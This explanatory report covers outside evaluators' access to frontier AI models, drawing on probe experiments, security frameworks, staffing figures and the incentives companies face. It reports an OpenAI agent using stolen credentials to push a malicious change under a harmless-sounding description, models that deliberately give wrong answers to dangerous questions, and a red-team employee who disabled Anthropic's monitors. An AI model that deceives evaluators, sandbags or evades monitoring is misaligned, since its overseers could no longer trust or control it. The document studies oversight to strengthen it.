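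AL2 is a realistic request. Charnock and colleagues call it "clearly within reach" because they think that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that existing safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. Developers have already offered fine-tuning and output probabilities in some form. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the British and American government institutes several versions of their classifiers, with details of known weaknesses. But no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model when the paper appeared in January 2026. Evaluators often get less than AL1. For example, METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the AL1 minimum.

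A contract needs to list the access it grants, because papers define the same access levels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three labels as Charnock and colleagues, but puts the raw chain of thought and the standing instructions at AL2 instead of AL1. It also includes the full weights in AL3. An evaluator who agrees to "AL1" without an itemised list could start work and find that the model's reasoning is hidden.

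### Does more access give better results?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues had already argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, an auditor who sees only outputs can try a limited number of inputs, chooses them with some bias, and may misjudge what caused an output without knowing how the model was designed. Charnock and colleagues cite its finding that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting jailbreaks and *backdoors*, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Stephen Casper is an author of both the 2024 paper and Charnock and colleagues' paper, so they are not independent opinions.

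Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, mention an auditing game from 2025 that supports Casper's argument. A team with access to the weights and training data uncovered the hidden objective of a model, while a team limited to an API did not. Outsiders most want deep access for problems like this, since a hidden objective may not show in a model's ordinary answers. But the comparison does not show whether the successful team needed the weights, the training data or both, and the teams may also have differed in skill.

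Goyal and colleagues ran their own experiments to separate the effects of different resources. They simulated the auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network that learns one audit task from labelled examples, and varied three things:

- **Access** began with the model's final output. The probe then got the output's raw score or probabilities, followed by more and more of the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.
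- **Data** meant the number of queries to the model.
- **Computing power** meant the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

They tried every combination 64 times, with different random choices each time, on three tasks.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
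| Detect whether the developer has swapped the model's response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | 4 open-weight models | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

#### Measuring unfairness

In the first task, the probe estimated a classifier's *fairness gap*, the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

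*gap = | average for group 1 − average for group 2 |*

More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the classifier's predictions alone gave a fairly accurate estimate.

This makes sense, because the gap is defined by the outputs. An auditor can measure an average, limited mainly by sample size. If *n* yes-or-no queries are split evenly between the two groups, the estimated gap has a standard error of at most 1/√*n*, which is 0.5 with four queries and 0.1 with 100. For such questions, an auditor should negotiate a higher query limit before asking to see inside the model.

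#### Catching a developer who cheats

In the second task, the auditor asked about one input and the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing a nearby input with the opposite prediction and similar confidence. A company could deceive an outside evaluator of a frontier model in a similar way by secretly answering some requests with a tamer version of the model.

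They measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen swapped response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

When the probe was given only predictions, its score stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average across the other settings, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the probe's score, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first hidden layer 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

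No amount of data could replace access here, because a bare yes or no contains no trace of the input that produced it. But access did not solve the problem either, since adding up the gains gives an average of only about 0.69 with every layer visible. That average includes the weakest probes and the smallest samples, so a well-equipped auditor would do better. Even so, a company that wants outsiders to trust its responses should let them verify which model is running rather than make them infer it.

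#### Detecting lies

The third task used language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The models had judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

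One hidden layer made a large difference. The layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Queries could replace much of that access, though not all of it:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using thirty times as many transcripts improved the result slightly less than one hidden layer did, and the best result came from using both. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

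The benefit of more access, and whether extra data could replace it, differed between models. With only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Mistral's model was also the exception to the general pattern, because deeper layers kept improving the score and extra data could make up for missing layers. An access rule calibrated on Gemma would therefore be too strict or too lax for Mistral's model.

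A lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would still not be safe to rely on by itself. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, a batch of 10,000 contains ten lies. The detector would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 500 false alarms, so only about one in 54 flagged replies would be a lie.

Goyal and colleagues found a bigger weakness when they tested the probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. With full access and the most data, AUROC fell from an average of 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure about harm picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Meta's and Mistral's models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. That kind of lie is especially worrying for capability testers, because a model that deliberately chose wrong answers to dangerous questions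 would look safer than it is.

On this kind of lie, the probes did best with output probabilities and slightly worse with access to hidden layers. With that access, more transcripts also lowered performance on unfamiliar lies in most cases. The probable cause is *overfitting*, in which a detector learns details of its examples that do not hold elsewhere. These probes may have learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor with deep access therefore also needs examples of many kinds of deception. Otherwise, the extra access may make the auditor more confident without improving detection.

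#### What carries over to frontier models

These experiments support a narrower version of Casper's main claim. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot catch a swapped response and detects lies less well than one who sees a hidden layer. But outputs are enough to answer some questions, initial access to a model's internals can provide most of the benefit, and further access can make a detector worse. In related work that Goyal and colleagues cite, lie detectors with access to internal states only slightly outperformed those without it.

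Charnock and colleagues wrote that different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable. In the experiments, this was true of the swapped responses, where more data did not help a probe that had only the predictions. It was mostly untrue of the fairness gap and partly true of lies. An evaluator who cannot get one kind of access should look for another way to answer the same question.

The exact figures should not go into a contract, though. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and learned from synthetic data. The language models were open models well behind the frontier systems of 2026, and the lies came from a benchmark. None of the tasks tested a dangerous ability such as writing an exploit. "Access" meant seeing outputs and activations, so the results do not show how much an evaluator would gain from fine-tuning the model or from seeing its weights, training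 data or internal documents. "Computing power" meant the size of the probe, whereas in evaluations of AI agents the term usually means the computation needed to run the agent for longer.

The contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they would in a real audit, where the auditor would not know which run was best. But a better method could achieve more with the same resources, and Goyal and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound.

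An auditor could not simply repeat the procedure on a closed model, because training and grading the probes requires every level of access as well as the correct answers. Auditors can best use such work by learning from open models which resource matters for a type of question, then asking for that resource first.

### What could leak, and how to prevent it

Access that helps an evaluator can also help a thief. Charnock and colleagues point out that an outsider can use output probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Protecting trade secrets is a major reason for companies to refuse access. Leaks can also be a security risk, because an attacker could use a list of weaknesses in the safeguards.

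Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. It draws on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI developers. Google supported the project and has an interest in how people weigh these risks, although including evaluators provides some balance.

The framework covers seven dangers: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the company built it, tampering, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that stays open after the work ends. Any of them can lead to harmful use of the model. The taskforce rates how much each kind of access contributes to each danger.

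- Reading internal states and weights gets a high rating for theft and for accidental exposure.
- Training data gets a high rating for reconstruction, because it reveals how the company built the model.
- Permission to change the model is the riskiest kind overall, with high ratings for tampering, jailbreaks, harmful use and lingering access.
- Ordinary queries get a high rating for jailbreaks and a medium one for theft, since a competitor can train a copy on a model's answers.

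A high rating means that the attack would be much harder without that access. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. A company also has to consider the marginal risk of giving evaluators access. Thousands of customers can already query a released model, so giving two evaluators the same access adds almost no risk, but giving them an unreleased version that never refuses could add a lot.

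The way a company provides access strongly affects the risk of a leak. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network, where Meta could not recall it. If the researchers had used the model on Meta's own servers, they would not have had a copy to leak.

The taskforce's safeguards follow from ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on time.

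| Danger | Technical safeguards | Rules and agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Secure enclaves, and systems that block the export of files | Vetting, logs of each session, and destruction of data afterwards |
| Reconstruction | An interface limited to the agreed tests | Review of query patterns, and a ban on collecting answers to train a copy |
| Jailbreaks | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment | A fixed testing period, and an agreed procedure for reporting weaknesses |
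| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaving the system | Security training, and a duty to report incidents |
| Stolen login details | Hardware security keys and multifactor authentication | Monitoring for unusual activity, and a security check of the evaluator |
| Lingering access | Login details that expire automatically | A checklist for closing accounts |

A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer where evaluators can run an approved test on a model's weights without copying them. Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy-preserving tools still need to become more efficient for very large computations, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at once. For most evaluations, a controlled interface on the company's own servers is more practical.

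The safeguards can also weaken the test. If the company logs and reviews every query, it learns the evaluator's private test questions and could train the next model on them. As a compromise, the company could restrict the logs to security staff and forbid their use in training. A ban on collecting the model's answers needs an exception for the transcripts that support the evaluator's findings.

The taskforce's list of safeguards has no separate entry for tampering, although the taskforce rates permission to change the model as most dangerous. The two frameworks also seem to conflict over this permission. Hurel and colleagues class fine-tuning as a way of changing the model, while Charnock and colleagues think AL2, which includes fine-tuning, is unlikely to create significant security risks. Much of the conflict disappears if evaluators fine-tune a separate copy that no customer uses. They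 could still strip the safeguards from that copy, so the company should keep it on its own systems and delete it when the work is done.

### Matching the question to the access

The table lists the minimum access evaluators need to answer each question usefully, assuming they have the skills and time to use it. The last column suggests a safeguard for each.

| Assessment question | Least access that answers it | Suggested safeguard |
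|---|---|---|
| Can an ordinary customer get dangerous help? | Outputs of the finished product, safeguards included | An agreed procedure for reporting jailbreaks |
| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | Outputs, with a high limit on queries | Review of query patterns by security staff |
| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | Outputs and chain of thought of a version without refusals, with the classifiers off | Vetted evaluators and an isolated environment |
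| How likely is a harmful answer that is too rare to sample? | Output probabilities | An interface limited to the agreed tests |
| Could an attacker restore a suppressed ability? | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | A separate copy that the company later deletes |
| Does the model lie, or recognise tests without saying so? | Activations from at least one layer, plus examples of several kinds of deception | Read-only access on the company's servers |
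| Do the responses come from the model the company names? | Activations, or supervised access to the system that runs the model | Inspection at the company's offices |
| What could a thief do with a stolen copy? | Permission to read and change the weights | A secure enclave with no export of files |
| Had the model already seen the test questions? | Searches of the training data | Searches that return matches without releasing the full dataset |
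| Did the company leave out bad results? | Complete internal test records, including failed and repeated runs | Reading on site, with hazardous details removed |
| Do the company's controls work in practice? | Logs, documents and staff, plus permission to test live systems | Company hardware and accounts that expire |

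## Staffing and scheduling an evaluation

Access to a model helps an evaluation team only if the team has the skills and time to use it. A team that can read the model's activations but has four days and no statistician may produce less reliable results than a well-staffed team that sees only outputs.

### The skills a team needs

An evaluation of a dangerous ability draws on five kinds of expertise. One person may cover two of them.

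| Expertise | Main work | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Drawing out the model's full ability, and building the tools it works with | The team mistakes a poor setup for a weak model |
| The field of the hazard | Choosing the tasks and judging the answers | The model passes a test of textbook knowledge that would not help a real attacker |
| Security | Containing the model, and protecting the evaluator's own access | The model gets out, or a thief gets in |
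| Statistics | Deciding how many runs to do and what they can show | The team reports a difference that is only chance |
| Audit practice | Tracing claims to records, and asking who chose the sample | The team treats the company's selection as the whole record |

The usual reason to bring in outsiders is their expertise in the hazard. NPR reports that this knowledge lets them think of new ways to probe a system and assess its risks more precisely. Their judgments also need checking, since the virologists who forecast the results of the laboratory trial with beginners were less accurate than the generalists.

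Interpreting some findings takes both security expertise and knowledge of how AI models work. The METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), monitors that could also read the employee's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attack almost immediately. Current models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a monitor can read their plans. METR concluded that current models would find the same attack very hard. A security specialist who didn't know how models reason could have called the monitoring weak because the employee's attack succeeded.

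Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026, someone stole an API key from METR, which noticed a large rise in model usage unrelated to any evaluation. METR (2026) traced the theft to a researcher's personal computing instance, revoked the researcher's access and told the AI company concerned. It found no further compromise, and has since tightened its rules on keeping credentials outside its own systems. An evaluator's key may give access to an unreleased model or one that never refuses, so a small research group needs better security than its size would suggest.

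Audit practice is the easiest of the five to overlook, because researchers can write a fluent report without it. In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen the first batch of transcripts, and later received a much fuller set.

### How long evaluators have had

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* criticized some companies for giving outsiders only several days with a new model. In July 2026, testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage cap.

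Evaluators who work inside a company have had longer, though the periods vary widely.

| Work in 2026 | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 before release | Not stated | 10 business days |
| Attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring | 1 | 3 weeks |
| Similar exercise at OpenAI | 2 | 3 weeks |
| Hugging Face investigation | 3 | 6 days on site |
| Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months |
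| METR's team at Anthropic | 6 | Ongoing |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the Apollo agreement, one of four that OpenAI signed on 16 November. Six people for four months is two years of work, against three weeks for the Anthropic pilot. Apollo has to assess four separate claims, among them that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research also took far longer than a normal pre-release test. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who says her colleagues worked on it for "the last few months".

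The most useful yardstick for how long testing before release should last is the minimum of 20 business days in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. METR had half that time with Opus 5.5.

A reasonable plan for the 20 days would be:

1. Three days to check the access and the test environment, including whether the model can reach the internet.
2. Five days to improve the instructions and tools until the score stops rising.
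3. Seven days for the main runs.
4. Three days to read transcripts and repeat doubtful runs.
5. Two days to write up the results and let the company correct factual errors.

A team with only ten days cannot halve every step, because the environment needs the same checks and the usage cap limits how fast the main runs can go. Elicitation and reading therefore lose the most time, although they are the steps most likely to reveal that a low score is wrong.

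Fast release schedules make it harder to schedule a 20-day test. Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out three weeks apart, so a 20-day test of Opus 5.5 would have had to start in August, before Mythos 5.1 was out. The evaluator would need either two teams or a standing arrangement with the company.

Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessments, and recommend detailed public reports on them at least every quarter. They also suggest contract templates and a company employee who coordinates the review. Both save evaluators time dealing with lawyers and finding the right engineer.

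### How many runs are enough

A model that fails a task ten times in a row may still be able to do it. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs fail is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce so many failures less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result:

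*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 20 runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

Ten failed attempts provide little reassurance about an attacker who can keep trying. If the true success rate is 26%, another ten attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. Ruling out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a success.

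The team should base the number of runs on the threat analysis. If one success would be catastrophic and attempts take little effort, the team needs enough runs to rule out even a very low success rate. If each failure would alert the victim, showing that the rate is below 5% may be enough.

Whether the plan is possible then depends on the usage cap. If one run takes ten hours, 59 runs take almost 25 days one at a time, but only 60 hours ten at a time. An evaluator should agree on the number of simultaneous runs as well as the number of days.

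The formula also assumes that the runs fail independently. If a tool in the test environment is broken, all 59 runs may fail for the same reason. Even a sound result applies only to the tested task, with the tested instructions and tools. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several agents, adds "a lot more sources of variance". Evaluators need more runs, in more settings, to account for that variance.

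#### A 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether models can complete a 32-step attack on a *range*, a simulated network built for practising attacks. One version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and a later version in 6 of 10.

These results show that the model can complete the attack, since one genuine success is enough to establish that, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and from 26% to 88% for the later one. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about 37% of the time. The later version is probably better, but the 20 runs are weak evidence that it is twice as good. The institute would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true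 success rates of 30% and 60%.

With fewer runs, the evaluation could have missed the ability. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail five out of five runs about 17% of the time.

The length of the attack also matters, because over many steps a small gain in reliability can double the number of completed attacks. If every step were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% success rate per step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. A model with a 90% success rate per step would finish only 3% of the time and would fail all of ten runs about 71% of the time. A report of "0 of 10" would make this model look harmless when a modest improvement would let it complete the attack regularly. Evaluators should therefore record how far each run got, which requires no extra runs.

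#### When more runs do not help

Repeated runs reduce chance error, but they cannot make up for a test that is too easy. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR needed harder tasks, because the model had solved some of the hardest in the set and failed too few to show the upper limit of its ability.

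Harder tasks can be expensive. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model. Canal would also be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company dismissed the problem and suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save money but expose real systems to the model being tested.

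### What the Hugging Face investigation cost

The investigation of OpenAI's agents shows that an evaluation can take much longer than scheduled. Wijk and colleagues planned two days on site in late July. They returned for two days in early August to run more experiments and find out how OpenAI had built the datasets, and for two more in mid-August to work with a fuller set of transcripts. In total, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

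The three investigators used roughly $400,000 in free API credits, or about $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for work on the message board and other experiments. Few evaluators could afford this themselves. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of the organisation's main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. At full price, this investigation would have taken 8% of such a budget.

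Besides money, the investigators needed OpenAI's help with access. OpenAI's safety classifiers at first interfered with the analysis because the transcripts were full of hacking, so OpenAI let the investigators use GPT-5.6 Sol with the cyber classifiers off, which they call crucial. It also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. In an ordinary pre-release test, either the classifiers or the lower limit could have used up much of the available time.

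#### What AI readers add

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each had been only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would have taken about 65,000 hours, which is more than ten years of full-time work for three people. Wijk and colleagues judge that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

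The AI agents could search everything, group the messages by subject and trace a message back to the agent that wrote it. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators struggled to check. The reports were often hard to follow and failed to highlight the most important findings.

Some of the errors were obvious, as when an agent preparing a draft figure missed a large amount of data and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Errors of judgement are harder to catch. An OpenAI agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the case, it suggested that the AI reader might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents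 on the message board had approved the change.

A second reading by a similar agent may repeat the bias of the first. Evaluators can get a more independent check by using a model from another developer, especially when the first reader is the same model as some of the agents under investigation, as it was here.

People still have to check a sample of the agents' factual claims against the transcripts. If they pick 59 claims at random and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the claims are wrong, by the same calculation as for the test runs. This check doesn't measure what the agents overlooked. To estimate that, the team can hide known examples of misconduct among the transcripts and count how many the agents find. An agent might find obvious examples and miss subtle ones, so the hidden set should include both.

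The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. AI readers are therefore best at finding passages for people to read. An important conclusion that rests only on an AI summary should carry a warning in the report.

### Evaluators' capacity and the demand for them

METR received $13.6 million in 2024. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, it secured in six months of 2026 commitments of about $71 million. That is more than five times as much in half the time, though donors may pay the commitments over several years.

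METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organization was short of talent rather than money. It had around 35 employees at the time and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. At that salary, $71 million would pay about 140 people for a year.

Evaluators compete for these people with the companies they assess. Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that AI companies have hired economists and philosophers who used to comment from outside. Median pay for American professors in those fields and in political science is $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim suspects that access to the models attracts these hires even more than the money. If he is right, embedded assessment may help evaluators recruit, because it offers some of that access without a job at the company.

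METR's wealth may also not be typical of the field. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said the problem is partly money and asked who would pay for the evaluators' work. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups.

OpenAI's first four embedded assessors are Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic has also approached Hugging Face and the British company Faculty. These eight organisations are not interchangeable. Goodfire studies the internal states of models and SecureBio studies biological risks, for example, so a developer may have only one or two to choose from for any one question.

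Demand could soon exceed this supply. In a statement published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the Act's duties on systemic risk. If each hosted a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, they would need 30 to 90 experienced people. METR's six are already about a sixth of the staff that Business Standard counted. Illinois's SB 315 will add annual compliance audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the law will apply from 1 January 2028 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

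A shortage of evaluators can also weaken the rules. The EU Code requires its signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models. But according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can claim an exemption if it cannot appoint a suitable evaluator. A company that starts looking two weeks before a release may find that every suitable evaluator is busy. When a company claims this exemption, an assessor should ask when it began its search, whom it approached and how much time it offered them.

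#### Who is left out

Most evaluation capacity is in a few rich countries. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. They asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access it needed.

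African researchers often contributed data, languages and test tasks, while institutions elsewhere controlled the infrastructure. Those who designed an evaluation without controlling its infrastructure were at most partly independent. The joint tests followed a similar pattern. Ten institutes took part, and the ones that led each test also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a 2025 test of AI agents and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model.

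Adan and colleagues worked from published documents, so they may have missed some work. They also note that the division of labour does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone. Still, a group that cannot run the models has to wait for someone else before it can repeat its tests on the next version. That leaves a gap in the assessment of any model sold worldwide, because testers in London or Singapore are unlikely to know which frauds would work on people in Nairobi.

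Adan and colleagues count free credits from AI companies as partial control, since the provider can withdraw them, and philanthropic grants as full control for as long as the money lasts. By that standard, even METR, the best-funded evaluator, lacks full control. It takes no money from AI companies but relies on significant free tokens from them for its evaluations and research.

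## Why companies have weak incentives to grant access

Even an evaluator with enough staff and money needs the developer's permission to inspect its systems. The developer bears most of the burden of granting access, while much of the benefit goes to other people. This mismatch is the usual explanation for Bengio's finding that companies typically lack strong incentives to give evaluators the access they need.

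### What access costs the company

A company that gives outside auditors access may have to delay a launch until it has their results. Its engineers, lawyers and security staff also have to vet the auditors, set up their equipment and answer their questions, though Charnock and colleagues point out that companies already do much of this for every new employee.

Leaks worry companies more. Evaluators who work in a company's offices may overhear conversations about unrelated projects, and staff may informally tell them things they have not told their own managers. Evaluators will also remember some of what they learn, such as how engineers approach a difficult problem, after they return their laptops. But employees have the same knowledge and can often move straight to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that an evaluator who has agreed to a waiting period before joining a rival could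 in some respects be the smaller risk.

An evaluator may also find something embarrassing, such as unauthorised activity by the company's agents that a publicly praised monitoring system missed. Once the finding is in writing, a court may order the company to hand it over. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its own security consultant's report. A company that releases a model after reading a warning may be harder to defend than one that never received the warning, so cautious lawyers have a reason to prefer not to receive one.

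Some of these losses hurt the company but not society as a whole. If a customer leaves for a rival during a delay, the rival gains roughly what the company loses. The company still counts that loss when it decides whether to grant access, and it leaves out the benefits that access would bring to others.

### An audit worth doing that nobody buys

In a hypothetical case, an audit costs a company $5 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion harm by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $10 million to society (0.01 × $1 billion), twice the cost of the audit. But the company would bear only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, so its own gain is $2 million. It declines the audit because that gain is less than the cost.

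More generally, a company that looks only at its own interests will accept an audit when:

*s × d × H + B > C*

Here *s* is the share of the harm the company would bear, *d* is the reduction in the probability of the harm, *H* is the size of the harm, *B* is any other benefit to the company, and *C* is the full cost to the company. If *B* is zero, the company in the example would agree only if it stood to bear more than half the harm.

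| Change to the example | Company's gain | Company's cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $5 million | Declines |
| The company would bear 60% of the harm | $6 million | $5 million | Accepts |
| The audit also brings in $4 million of profit from customers who trust the company more | $6 million | $5 million | Accepts |
| The same $4 million, but the delay costs $3 million | $6 million | $8 million | Declines |

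The argument is weaker for very large harms. Suppose an accident would destroy a company worth $1 trillion. A $5 million audit would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that accident by more than one in 200,000, even counting only the company's own losses. A company that declines must doubt that the audit would change anything, or expect it to cost far more than the fee.

Some evidence suggests that companies limit access mainly for reasons other than the fee. The nonprofit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will take no payment for its work, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs. OpenAI still restricts what Transluce may see and publish. Because the price is close to zero, these limits probably reflect concerns about secrecy, delay and loss of control.

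### Competition and the disadvantage of going first

Take the third row of the table, where the audit leaves the company $1 million better off. Now add a rival in the same position. If only one of them does the audit, the other releases its model sooner and takes $3 million of profit from it. The company's result depends on what both do:

| | Rival does the audit | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company does the audit | Gains $1 million | Loses $2 million |
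| Company skips it | Gains $3 million | No change |

Whatever the rival does, the company ends up $2 million better off by skipping the audit, and the same is true for the rival. So both skip it and gain nothing, although each would have gained $1 million if both had been audited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on customers choosing whichever company releases first. If enough of them preferred the audited model, the company that skipped the audit would lose business and have a reason to get one.

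Publishing an evaluator's findings can also make a company that grants access look worse than one that refuses. Suppose two companies each have ten serious faults in their safety systems. One invites an evaluator, who finds six and publishes them, and the company repairs all six. It now has four faults to its rival's ten, but it is the only one to have received bad publicity. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned companies in this way while shielding those that stay out, and that fewer companies may then take part or allow deep access.

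Customers could correct this by treating a missing report as a bad sign, but that works only when reports are common enough for their absence to stand out. So far, few developers have had this kind of scrutiny.

### The promises of September 2026

Several companies have volunteered to grant access, which is the best evidence against the economic argument. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, without waiting for its rivals. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.

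OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access the same day. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signalled general support. Later that month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement whose four safety measures include independent evaluation.

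No law required these promises, but they followed the Hugging Face attack and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher, when lawmakers were paying close attention. An executive can also make a promise in a day, but its drawbacks become clear only when lawyers write the contract.

#### The argument over who controls publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, though one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

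The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the second rule applied to whole organisations, METR could not work at both Anthropic and OpenAI at once, and developers would have even fewer evaluators to choose from.

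Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, as it normally does, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

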